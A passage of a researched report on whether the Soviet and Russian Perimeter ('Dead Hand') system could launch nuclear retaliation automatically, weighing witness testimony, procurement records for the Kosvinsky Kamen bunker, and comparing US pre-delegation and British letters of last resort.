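These accounts otherwise agree, but they share informants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The chapter acknowledges in a note that there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system, and it names Blair and Yarynich among its sources. Yarynich also informed both Blair and Thompson, and Podvig's 2025 paper cites a book by Yarynich for the conditions at the reserve post. If Yarynich misremembered something, all of these accounts may repeat the mistake.

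None of these writers knows how much freedom the duty crew had. In Blair's account, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest of the apparatus works by itself, which sounds like very little freedom. Thompson describes a junior officer who suddenly has the power to destroy the United States. Podvig says the extent of the crew's autonomy is unknown.

### The plan to launch unless told to stop

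The chapter also describes an earlier plan with no duty crew at the final step. At the first signs of an attack, the leader would activate Perimeter's command station, starting a fixed countdown. The command rockets would launch automatically unless the station received an order to stop before the countdown ended. A leader who learned that the warning was false could cancel the launch, but if a decapitation strike killed the leader first, the launch would go ahead and bring on the retaliation the strike was meant to prevent.

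Explosions are not among the plan's triggers. If the rockets had to wait for explosions, nobody would have needed to cancel after a false warning, since there would have been no explosions to set them off. The plan therefore probably relied on silence alone, which would make it a purely fail-deadly system. A leader could activate the station at noon and learn ten minutes later that the warning was false. If a flooded cable or faulty receiver then blocked his stop order, the missiles would launch although nobody had attacked.

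Soviet decision makers rejected the plan because of this danger. According to the chapter, they considered the chance that nobody could stop the algorithm once it was running, and by all indications they never deployed Perimeter in that form. In the version with a duty crew, the same broken cable alone would not cause a launch. Detectors would also have to register explosions that had not happened, and the crew would have to act on the false readings.

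Other parts of the command system show similar caution. Gennady Khromov, the military-industrial official whose notes on retaliation Podvig published, told him in 2002 that the designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The system also blocked the leader's launch order until the early-warning network had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would together have had to tell officers to generate that signal by hand, so the leader could not start a nuclear war alone. Engineers with these standards had good reason to reject a design in which one broken link could start a war, even though a launch after a missed stop order would technically have been authorised.

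### Belyakov's complaint

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for the military industry, wrote an internal memorandum on making the strategic forces more effective. He complained that too little attention had been paid to an important proposal "to create a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He wrote that the top command would activate it in a crisis and notify the adversary. Podvig published a copy of the memorandum in 2006 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, and called the proposed system a doomsday machine. Belyakov evidently used "fully automated" to mean automatic, with no person making the final decision.

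The memorandum is the best single piece of evidence on the question because Belyakov wrote it at the time, for colleagues, and wasn't trying to impress a foreigner or defend his career. An official in his position would hardly have asked for a system to be created if it already existed. The part about notifying the adversary also shows that at least one senior official agreed with Kahn and Schelling that the threat should be public.

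Still, his department dealt with developing and producing weapons. The military decided how to operate them, and the General Staff could have had an option that it did not tell him about. The memorandum shows that in 1985 the leadership had not adopted automatic retaliation as its policy. It is weaker evidence about what the equipment could have done if ordered.

### Four witnesses who disagree

Four of the officials Hines interviewed spoke directly about an automatic trigger. All four had worked close to the subject, but their accounts contradict one another.

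| Witness | Post in Soviet times | Interview | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | First deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, in charge of control systems | December 1992 | It existed, but was off until a crisis |
| Danilevich | General Staff officer and main author of its manual on strategy | December 1992 | The General Staff considered it too dangerous and dropped it |
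| Kataev | Senior adviser in the party department for the defence industry | June 1993 | It was one of two ways to launch the command rockets |
| Surikov | Deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute | September 1993 | He designed it, but the military rejected it |

Korobushin brought up the system while answering a question about an American directive of 1980, which press reports had linked to early attacks on Soviet leaders and command posts. He told Hines and colleagues that the directive would have been futile because a system called the Dead Hand would launch every remaining missile even if the Americans destroyed all the leaders and command centres. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewers asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he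 replied that the system was not on and would be activated only in a crisis.

Hines later wrote that Korobushin had revealed the system somewhat spontaneously and with anger. Korobushin was a general telling his former enemies that their plan could never have worked, so he had a reason to make the retaliation sound certain. But control systems were his job, and his answer about earthquakes was modest.

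Vitaly Kataev's account is the more detailed of the two, but it isn't independent. He took part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Kataev's office, and gave his own version six months later. He said the centre could launch the command rockets directly if there was too little time for the normal procedure. Alternatively, the leader could "unblock" a mechanism that normally prevented firing, and control would pass to local triggers attached to each command rocket. Their sensors would respond to light, seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density, and the rocket would fly and launch its assigned group of missiles.

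Kataev mentioned neither a duty crew nor a check on contact with Moscow. He stressed that a leader would unblock the mechanism only in extreme danger and would expect to be dead when the rockets launched. But if the leader survived, explosions alone would still set off the missiles in the system Kataev described, and the leader could not decide against retaliating. This fits badly with Khromov's statement to Podvig that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single nuclear explosion if they thought it was an accident.

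Danilevich at first seems to support both sides. Asked about the Dead Hand, he told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union had built a missile system in which, after seismic activity showed that a massive attack had landed, a rocket would go up and signal the automatic use of the remaining weapons. The interviewer pointed out that in the American equivalent somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket. "Yes, that's right," Danilevich answered, adding that the signal was then transmitted automatically. A few minutes later he called automatic retaliation "a dangerous business" that could cause an accidental nuclear war, and said the idea had been rejected and never put into practice.

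Danilevich's statements are consistent if he was distinguishing the relay of the launch order from the decision to launch. In that reading, a person launched the command rocket once there was evidence of a real attack, and the rest was automatic, which is how Yarynich described Perimeter. Some doubt remains because the transcriber could not make out a few words where Danilevich was saying whether anyone had built the automatic version.

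Viktor Surikov contradicted Korobushin most directly. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the Dead Hand, including seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or could not communicate. The director of his institute and the party secretary for the military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, apparently while chief of the General Staff between 1984 and 1988, on the advice of Korobushin, a trusted general. As a result, Surikov said, the trigger "was never realized".

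Hines could not check this with Akhromeev, who had killed himself in 1991. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had himself stopped the system that he told the Americans existed. He might have passed off a rejected design as a working system to make his point about decapitation. Alternatively, he might have opposed Surikov's design because the rocket forces already had a trigger of their own. Belyakov's memorandum makes the second explanation less likely, because in 1985 he was still asking for such a system to be created. The memorandum and Surikov's story may well concern the same proposal, though neither proves it.

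### Who was in a position to know

The sensors that Kataev listed are almost the same as the ones Surikov said he had designed. Kataev may have known the system from design papers and assumed that the forces had put it into service. He told Hines that his department did not control how the forces used their weapons, so his testimony is much better evidence of what engineers proposed than of what duty officers did. He also worked in the department that Belyakov headed when he wrote the memorandum, and Belyakov evidently did not think that the automatic system existed.

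Hines asked General Yuri Kirshin, a military historian who had served on the General Staff, whether Korobushin or Danilevich would be better informed, and Kirshin chose Danilevich. He said a small group in the General Staff's operations directorate settled the most sensitive questions and did not share them with the services. Korobushin, he said, had great technical knowledge but would not necessarily have known the purpose of the orders he carried out.

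This helps to explain another disagreement between the two men. Korobushin insisted that the Soviet Union had never studied limited nuclear strikes, while Danilevich said that the General Staff had planned several kinds and kept the rocket forces out of the planning. But Hines had asked Kirshin about doctrine, such as whether to strike first. Whether a sensor could fire a rocket is a question about equipment, on which Korobushin's technical knowledge counts for more.

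Surikov is the most convincing witness on the trigger. He said that his design was not adopted, though designers usually like to say that theirs were. He and Kataev worked at the same Moscow institute after the Cold War and helped Hines to arrange interviews, so they could easily have agreed on a story, but they didn't. However, Surikov could speak with authority only about his own design, and he might not have known about another trigger built elsewhere.

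Hines concluded that the Soviet Union had very probably deployed the command rockets, that Surikov's institute had probably taken the automatic trigger as far as a design and possibly a prototype, and that it was unclear whether the trigger was ever fully deployed and activated. This is a fair reading, but his thesis is less careful about dates. In it he writes that the automatic system was operational by the late 1970s, citing Kataev and other sources. But in the interview record, Kataev was asked only whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, and he answered that they definitely were by the early 1980s. His answer was about the rockets, which every witness agrees existed, not the automatic system.

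The summary most readers have seen also makes the evidence for an automatic trigger look stronger than it is. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that "several" interviewees described the trigger as deployed, but of the four men it cites, only Korobushin and Kataev said so. It also names Blair and the military historian Steven Zaloga as writers who thought Perimeter went into service with an automatic trigger.

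### Blair and Hoffman

Blair's account of Perimeter, published in the New York Times in October 1993, drew on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details. In his version, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and from then on the bunker can act by itself. If its equipment detects a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it assembles a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away, which then launch automatically.

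Blair called the apparatus automatic, but he also placed a small team in the bunker. His account supports Korobushin if the team only kept the equipment running, and Yarynich if the team had to act before the order could go out. Podvig thought that Blair had confused the automatic launch of individual missiles without their crews with an automatic decision to retaliate. The criticism is fair, because the automatic launch of the missiles is well attested but doesn't show who decides to send the rockets.

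The journalist David Hoffman concluded in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Perimeter left the launch decision to people. In a similar account that the blog Daily Kos (2009) reposted, Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic system, decided that it was too risky to trust computers with the choice, and put men in the bunker as a "human firewall". In this account, the Dead Hand was the abandoned plan, and Perimeter was the system the Soviet Union built. Kataev and Surikov used "Dead Hand" for the sensor trigger, and Podvig uses it for the whole approach to command. Some of the disagreement about whether the Dead Hand existed comes from people using the name for these three different things.

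### Automatic, automated, or both

The claim that the Soviet Union kept an automatic system in service, ready to switch on in a crisis, rests mainly on Korobushin and Kataev. Korobushin's job put him in a position to know, so his account should not be dismissed. But Kataev had heard that account before giving his own, and the trigger's designer, a senior General Staff planner and a memorandum from the time all contradict the claim. It is the least likely of the possibilities.

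The evidence is much stronger for an automated system that left a person to decide whether to send the order. Yarynich described such a system, the 2001 chapter and Hoffman agree with him, and Danilevich's answers fit it best. Belyakov's complaint would also make sense with this design. Many of these accounts go back to Yarynich, but Danilevich, Surikov and Belyakov do not appear to depend on him.

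A third possibility is that Perimeter could run in automatic mode but nobody used it that way. In 2006 Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine and that Perimeter had no automatic response. In 2025 he wrote only that the command system had never operated in automatic mode. In 2026 he wrote that the automatic capability had existed in the 1980s, commenting on a retired Russian general's statement that an upgraded command post can work in both automatic and non-automatic modes.

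This is technically plausible, because a system that already has detectors, contact checks and a transmitter needs little more than a connection that replaces the operator's key. It would also explain why Korobushin described a system that was real but "not on". For the Soviet period, though, no published document shows that anyone installed the connection, and Surikov's testimony suggests that Akhromeev refused it. The lack of a document is weak evidence either way, since Soviet officials guarded such details long after the Cold War. Podvig recalled on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) that even Khromov, who spoke to him very openly, would not answer every question.

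The most important missing document is the duty crew's instructions, which would show whether the officers were allowed to withhold the order once the conditions were met.

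## What tests, procurement records and official statements show about the system in service

Instead of those instructions, outsiders have the tracks of some test flights, many Russian purchase orders, and a few public remarks by generals and politicians.

### The test flights

Soviet crews test-flew command rockets between 1979 and 1986. The best-known flight, which Blair reconstructed in 1993, took place on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, a test range near the lower Volga, and broadcast a launch order in flight. More than a thousand kilometres away in Kazakhstan, an SS-18, the heaviest Soviet silo missile, received the order and launched. It flew to Kamchatka, the Pacific peninsula where Soviet long-range test missiles usually came down. American intelligence took the two launches for ordinary tests because nothing in their flight paths connected them.

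The exercise is good evidence that the final steps worked, with a rocket transmitting in flight and a distant silo missile acting on the broadcast. But it was an easy test, with a single receiver, a date chosen in advance, and no nuclear explosions to disturb the radio signal. It also doesn't show whether Korobushin or Surikov was right about an automatic trigger.

Perimeter entered service in January 1985, according to Khodorkovsky, so the November exercise may have been a final trial. Engineers were still testing command rockets a year later.

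### Four generations of command rocket

The first command rocket was kept in a silo. Khodorkovsky lists three successors, all mobile. Gorn was based on the Pioneer, a truck-mounted medium-range missile, and Sirena on the Topol, an intercontinental one. The latest, Sirena-M, uses the newer Yars missile, and Russia planned to have it delivered by 2025.

A silo is much easier to hit than a truck that has driven off into a forest, because an enemy can aim at its fixed position, and extra concrete protected it less as missiles grew more accurate. A one-megaton warhead would destroy a command rocket's silo if it landed within roughly 300 metres. The 455-kiloton warhead that the United States put on its Trident II submarine missile in 1990 would have to land within about 230 metres, but outside estimates put that missile's typical miss at around 100 metres. On these figures, about 97 in every 100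 warheads that arrived would destroy the silo.

Arms control probably hurried the replacement of Gorn, which was built on the Pioneer missile. A 1987 treaty with the United States required the Soviet Union to destroy its Pioneers.

Podvig writes that later versions of the system can send the launch order to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers as well as to silos. Outside the silos, a person still has to act on the message.

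Ordering a fourth generation suggests that Russia never gave the system up. It does not reveal whether Sirena-M arrived on time.

### What Russian officials have said

Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in December 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He said that if the ordinary signal could not reach some of the launchers, Perimeter's rockets could transmit the order instead. He had good reason to make retaliation sound certain, yet he described a backup radio link. He didn't mention sensors or say who would give the order if the leadership were dead.

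Viktor Yesin, chief of the rocket forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996, said in November 2018 that Perimeter would set off only a limited number of missiles, according to Lenta.ru's *Data on Russia's Superweapon in the Urals Draws Comment* (2026). Any backup command system is limited in this way, because it can reach missiles that the ordinary signal misses but cannot launch those that the first strike has already destroyed.

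The best-known public reference to the Dead Hand came during a social media quarrel between Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was then deputy chairman of the Security Council. In late July 2025 Trump, who was pressing Russia to end its war in Ukraine, called the Russian economy dead and warned Medvedev that he was entering dangerous territory. Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous a "dead hand" that does not exist in nature could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered.

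Medvedev's joke contains no information about the system, but it shows how far Russia has moved from the Soviet habit of silence. The threat made sense only because his readers already knew the name. It is impossible to tell whether the name itself alarmed Trump. He objected to Medvedev's statements in general, and American missile submarines can reach Russia from their normal patrol areas anyway.

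### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

On 26 September 2026 The Sunday Times, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Khodorkovsky, published an investigation into a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. Russian documents call the site Object 1335, and its code name is Grot ("grotto").

The main source was a public database of Russian military purchases. Danwatch copied more than two million documents from it during 2024, using scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus, while Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access. The documents included hundreds of floor plans of missile bases. The reporters compared the purchases with satellite images and interviewed soldiers who had served at the base.

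From 2018 the Defence Ministry placed thousands of orders for Object 1335. The Ukrainian news outlet NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) gives the fullest list, which includes 170 kilometres of steel pipe, 56,500 tonnes of cement and at least 22,000 tonnes of steel. The ministry also ordered mine ventilation systems, earthquake-resistant electrical equipment, and filters against chemical agents, biological agents and radioactive dust.

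*Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), published by The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, adds figures for 2020, one of the two peak years. Compared with the totals, these figures suggest when the builders were fitting out the chambers.

| Item | 2018 to August 2024 (NV) | 2020 alone (The Insider) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical cable | about 600 km | 361 km |
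| Lamps | 14,000 | 5,429 |
| Transformers | 30 | 30 |
| Ventilation units | 182 | 160 |

Nearly all the ventilation and every transformer date from that year. Heavy electrical equipment usually goes in after the digging, so much of the new space was probably ready for electronics by about 2021.

Danwatch acknowledged that the totals are minimums, and the cement suggests how much may be missing. Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the cement would make around 150,000 cubic metres of concrete. That much concrete would also need about 270,000 tonnes of sand and stone, but the investigators found orders for 13,000 tonnes. The builders may have made up the difference by crushing rock they dug out of the mountain. If not, most of the orders for sand and stone are missing from the files.

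The files go back to 2011, so the surge in 2018 looks real. The last orders date from August 2024, but Danwatch was collecting files during 2024, so the list may end there only because the collecting stopped.

The Dossier Center counted at least 24 underground spaces on a shared compressed-air system. The main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits in a straight line, and one former soldier said people travelled through the tunnels by bus. In 2019 the ministry bought cooling equipment with a combined capacity of about 5 megawatts. A thousand people at rest give off roughly 0.1 megawatts of heat, so the cooling must be mostly for machines. The Dossier Center reasonably took these to be transmitters, computers and other communications equipment, although generators also produce heat.

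One tender called for control and communications systems and permanent quarters for staff, including those on combat duty. So people serve inside the mountain, but the tender doesn't show what, if anything, they decide, because a post that could launch by itself would still need technicians and guards.

Procurement records can show the scale and dates of the construction, but not whether the system operates in automated or automatic mode. The difference might be a single switch or a few lines of code, which would be hard to spot in records covering 600 kilometres of cable. Authority to launch depends on orders and codes, which do not appear in the Defence Ministry's tenders.

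### Reactivated, or never switched off?

Danwatch wrote that analysts had thought for decades that Object 1335 was dormant, and presented the building work as the system's return. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert at Stanford University, told Danwatch that the simplest explanation was that Russia was probably "putting the Dead Hand back into operation".

Podvig replied on 30 September that Russia could not reactivate something it had never switched off. He agreed that the upgrade was large, but saw no evidence that it had changed how Russian nuclear command works. Object 1335 is one of many reserve posts, some of them aircraft, and he considered maintaining them a normal part of running a nuclear force, not a sign of paranoia in Moscow.

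His best evidence came from the investigation itself, in which the Dossier Center had found a photograph of a poster on the history of military unit 20003, which operates the bunker. According to the poster, designers first proposed a command post of "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980, and construction began in 1982 and has continued "to the present day".

The same chronology explains the choice of mountain. In 1981 surveyors measured how well the rock conducted electricity and found it unusually "transparent" to radio. Rock that conducts poorly absorbs less of a radio signal, so an antenna buried inside it can transmit to the outside. Skin depth is the distance over which a signal fades to about 37 percent of its strength. At 30 kilohertz, a frequency low enough to reach submarines, the skin depth is about 29 metres in rock with a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres and about 290 metres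 if the resistivity is 10,000. The planners needed a mountain that would protect the crew and still let them communicate by radio, and the site makes little sense unless the people inside were meant to send orders out.

A unit is unlikely to mention idle years in its own history, so the poster alone doesn't prove that the bunker was always on duty, but other evidence supports Podvig. In 2011, seven years before the surge in orders, Karakayev said that Perimeter was on combat duty. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had worked on Perimeter's original development, returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. Podvig dates Khalin's part in upgrading the bunker to after 2005. This looks like a long modernisation that sped up in 2018 rather than a reactivation.

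The Insider reports that Khalin wrote in 2022 of work at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in a 2025 publication that the facility went on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. If the old post had been working all along, Andreyev was probably referring to the new control equipment.

Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies in Norway, linked the upgrade to the American bunker-busting bombs used against Iran. The strikes cannot explain the purchases in the files, because the United States first dropped its heaviest bunker busters on Iran in June 2025, after those purchases. Fear of the bomb itself might explain them, since the Americans had been developing it for years. Lewis's view that Russia worries about growing American capabilities in general fits the dates better.

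### Khalin's two modes

The most disputed evidence in the investigation comes from Khalin's writing about Perimeter in *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the rocket forces. In one article he wrote that Russia's leaders now had the technical means to retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In 2026 he wrote that Object 1335 had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

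Engineers generally distinguish between the two Russian words, and a man who led work on the controls is unlikely to have confused them. Khodorkovsky therefore treats the statement as new information, though he says the leadership would still have to put the system into automatic mode first.

Podvig replies that the capability already existed in the 1980s, but he cites no document and argues only that Soviet procedure made such a mode possible in principle. His claim is hard to reconcile with Surikov's story of Akhromeev's refusal. If Surikov and Khalin are both right, Russia has since built an option that the Soviet General Staff rejected.

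They could both be right in a less alarming way. Surikov's sensors were meant to fire the command rockets directly, whereas Khalin was writing about a control system in a staffed bunker. There, automatic mode might only mean that the equipment can send the order if the crew is dead or unable to act. Khalin's published words don't make clear whether he meant this. He also had reasons to speak proudly of his own work, and describing retaliation as unstoppable serves his country's interest in deterrence.

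Even if accurate, his statement describes only what the equipment can do. It is not evidence that a Russian leader has ever selected automatic mode or has standing orders to select it in a crisis.

### Reactions in Russia

The Kremlin did not answer the investigators' questions. Over the next few days, most Russian comment came from journalists and retired officers, who contradicted one another.

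The most surprising coverage came from the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, which published Marina Yesina's *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (2026) on 27 September. The article repeated the findings without disputing them and went further than Danwatch had, describing a control system based on artificial intelligence that decides by itself whether to launch the command rockets. It also described a timer mode, in which the system acts unless someone switches it off in time.

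The article appeared in a state newspaper, but it reads like a compilation of popular accounts rather than an official admission. The timer it describes is the countdown plan that Soviet decision makers rejected. The article also quotes a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", apparently a garbled version of Valery Yarynich, who died in 2012 and had always maintained that people made the final decision.

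The next day the state broadcaster Vesti interviewed Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel. *Expert Khodarenok Explains the Purpose of the Russian Perimeter System* (Yelizaveta Tyulyubaeva, 2026) reports him as saying that an enemy could never escape retaliation by paralysing the leadership. He said Perimeter would activate the nuclear forces if nuclear strikes had hit Russia and contact with the leaders was lost, the two conditions usually described. He did not explain whether an officer would have to act on them.

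Lenta.ru reported that another military commentator, Yuri Knutov, found it plausible that Russia had put Perimeter facilities in the Urals. On 1 October the site published *Russia Comments on the Modernisation of the Soviet Nuclear Retaliation System* (2026), which introduced Object 1335 as a name used in the West, although Russian tenders and the unit's own poster use it.

The closest thing to a denial was Olivera Ikodinović's *A Secret Bunker, the "Dead Hand" and a New Russian Nuclear Weapon* (2026), published in Serbian by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which dismissed the reports as untrue. The analyst Alexei Leonkov told Ikodinović that Perimeter did not fit current Russian doctrine, which allows a nuclear response to an attempted nuclear attack and even to a massive conventional one. He argued that Russia therefore had no real need for a fully automated system that reacted only after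 its leaders were dead.

Leonkov confuses the question of when leaders may order a nuclear strike, which a doctrine sets out, with the question of how the order reaches the missiles. Karakayev had described Perimeter as a way of delivering orders that would not otherwise arrive, and a doctrine cannot do that if the leaders are killed before they send the order.

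## What American, British and international records say about who may order retaliation

American and British planners, like the Soviet General Staff, had to plan for an attack that killed everyone authorized to order retaliation. They mainly chose people in advance and trusted them to act. The American and British written record is much better than the Russian one, but only because historians spent years appealing secrecy decisions.

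### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower began pre-delegating authority in the mid-1950s by authorising officers to use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation, which officials took more than two years to turn into instructions for individual commanders. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published most of the text, eight years after Burr's research institute first asked for it.

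The authority went to a few senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would hear of the instructions and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody. He also did not want these commanders to pass the authority down without his approval to officers such as the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. He said that letting a local commander decide would be "getting pretty far out".

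A commander's authority to use nuclear weapons depended on what the enemy was attacking. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson in a memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. Commanders did not have to consult anyone before firing at bombers in the upper atmosphere or at submarines about to launch missiles. Eisenhower had considered this much less serious, because the explosions would be far from towns. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States or its forces abroad, a commander first had to make every effort to reach the president, unless the delay would mean losing his command. If the president could not be reached and the United States itself was under attack, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to strike the Soviet Union. A commander overseas could use nuclear weapons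 against the forces attacking him, but not against Soviet territory unless the American homeland was also under attack.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces, with long gaps, the Joint Chiefs' instructions to Strategic Air Command. The instructions allowed retaliation only if a nuclear attack on the United States had been confirmed by procedures the president had approved and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs. Perimeter's conditions were almost exactly the same, but under the American instructions a general judged whether they had been met.

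Eisenhower added other limits. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or whoever was acting in his place. A draft from February 1957, which The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* summarises, restricted commanders to the weapons and military targets they needed and required them to report any use at once. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains an order to warn the crews of retaliatory aircraft that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets. The ability to recall crews was a safeguard while aircraft carried most American weapons, but missiles could not be recalled.

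The instructions were weakest in defining an attack. Burr notes that they made no clear distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overrun the Americans in West Germany while the president was out of reach, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself. Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume authority "through accident or misinformation".

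### A full response against two countries

Johnson approved an updated version of the instructions in March 1964, under the code name Furtherance. Notes by his military aide show that the line of authority was uncertain even outside a crisis. If commanders could not reach the president, they were to turn to the vice president, and after him to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. But the United States had no vice president at the time, because Johnson had left that office to become president when John F. Kennedy was killed, and the next in line by law was the Speaker of the House, not McNamara.

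*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) uses the record of an October 1968 meeting to show what standing orders required if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

Clark Clifford, who had succeeded McNamara, told the meeting that the orders were meant to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command, according to notes obtained by the National Security Archive. He recommended that commanders be able to retaliate against one country alone and to limit the response, and that they answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the change essential and the old plan "dangerous". The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the new orders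 the next day.

This was the closest the United States is known to have come to a dead hand. No machine was involved in the decision, but once the conditions in the old orders were met, a general following them would have had only one response available, much like Podvig's officer who turns a key when a light comes on. Even if the general had worked out that the attack was an accident, his orders would still have required him to destroy two countries. The National Security Archive had earlier interpreted pre-delegation partly as a way for presidents to avoid an all-out war. The 1968 record weakens that interpretation because, although the limits on commanders overseas support it, the orders for responding to an attack on the United States itself do not.

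By late 1968 the orders also set out how a commander's personal authority would pass to someone else if he was unavailable. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether pre-delegation had survived afterwards, or whether plans to protect the president's legal successors had replaced it.

Blair wrote in 1993 that versions of this delegated authority had lasted at least until the mid-1980s and presumably still applied. He considered it the American equivalent of the Soviet doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people who could order a launch. He also wrote that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes needed for an all-out strike, despite the public belief that only a president has them. If so, generals could have used their authority, which would have been useless without the codes.

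### Rockets and aircraft

A general with authority and codes also has to reach the people who launch the weapons. The United States built the Emergency Rocket Communications System to send orders even if cables were cut and transmitters on the ground were wrecked. The Air Force first mounted radio transmitters on small rockets in Nebraska, then in 1967 moved them to Minuteman II missiles in Missouri. After receiving a valid order, a launch crew could record a short voice message on the transmitter and fire the rocket, which repeated the message as it flew. A transmitter 1,000 kilometres up is above the horizon for anyone within about 3,400 kilometres, so a few rockets could cover the whole United States and much of the ocean around it.

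An American command rocket broadcast its message to crews in bombers, other aircraft and launch centres, who still had to check that the message was genuine and carry out the launch. A Soviet command rocket signalled the missiles themselves and could launch them from their silos even if nobody there was alive.

The United States could launch silo missiles whose crews had been killed, but it needed another crew to do so. From February 1961 until July 1990, Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times. A general on board could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters in Nebraska. From 1967 the crew could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio, by turning keys on board. The aircraft was hard to target because it kept moving, and the general did not need seismic sensors to know whether his headquarters was still answering.

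The United States wound down most of this as the Cold War ended. The Air Force stopped the continuous flights in 1990 but kept crews ready on the ground. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the Minuteman II force off alert, and the command rockets were retired with it. Russia went on to develop new command rockets. Navy aircraft took over the Looking Glass mission in 1998, and they can both launch the silo missiles and relay orders to submarines.

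### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and has had at least one on patrol at all times since 1969. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) gives the best public account of how they would receive an order. Gower, who commanded two submarines and later ran nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence, used only information that was already public. Only the prime minister can order a launch, though in a crisis he or she may name deputies to take over if the prime minister dies. When the air force carried the weapons, its strike commander could order their use as a last resort.

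The letters of last resort apply if the prime minister, the deputies and most of the communications are gone. Soon after taking office, each prime minister is briefed on the options and writes to the commander of each of the four submarines. The letters are handwritten and identical, according to Forces News, and are kept in a safe inside another safe. Only the sitting prime minister knows what they say.

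A commander may open the letter only after a long procedure that Gower calls complex and exhaustive. Its details are secret. A submarine on patrol keeps radio silence because a transmission could give away its position, so the commander can't ask whether London has survived. The historian Peter Hennessy explains, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2007) discusses, that the commander can only search the airwaves for anything still being broadcast. Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is on the air.

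The commander is therefore interpreting silence, as Perimeter's equipment does, but he can compare many channels. The navy sends its messages by several routes and on several frequencies, and Gower writes that in more than fifty years it has never failed to get a test firing message through. A fault in the submarine's receivers could silence all of these routes at once, but a commander who can hear French stations and no British ones knows that his radio works.

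A British submarine commander also has plenty of time to decide. The missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire and have no targets loaded, and nobody is likely to find the submarine in the meantime. He could listen for days, whereas a bunker crew in the Urals might have to decide before the next warhead arrives.

Reports differ on what the letters can order. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) quotes a list that the Guardian published in 2016: retaliate, use your own judgement, put yourself under American command if the United States still exists, or go to Australia. Forces News also gives four options, but combines the American and Australian ones and adds an order not to retaliate. Nobody has confirmed either list. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence told Pashby that it held no documents on the options. The ministry also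 indicated that letters are not kept once a new prime minister replaces them, so historians will probably never read one.

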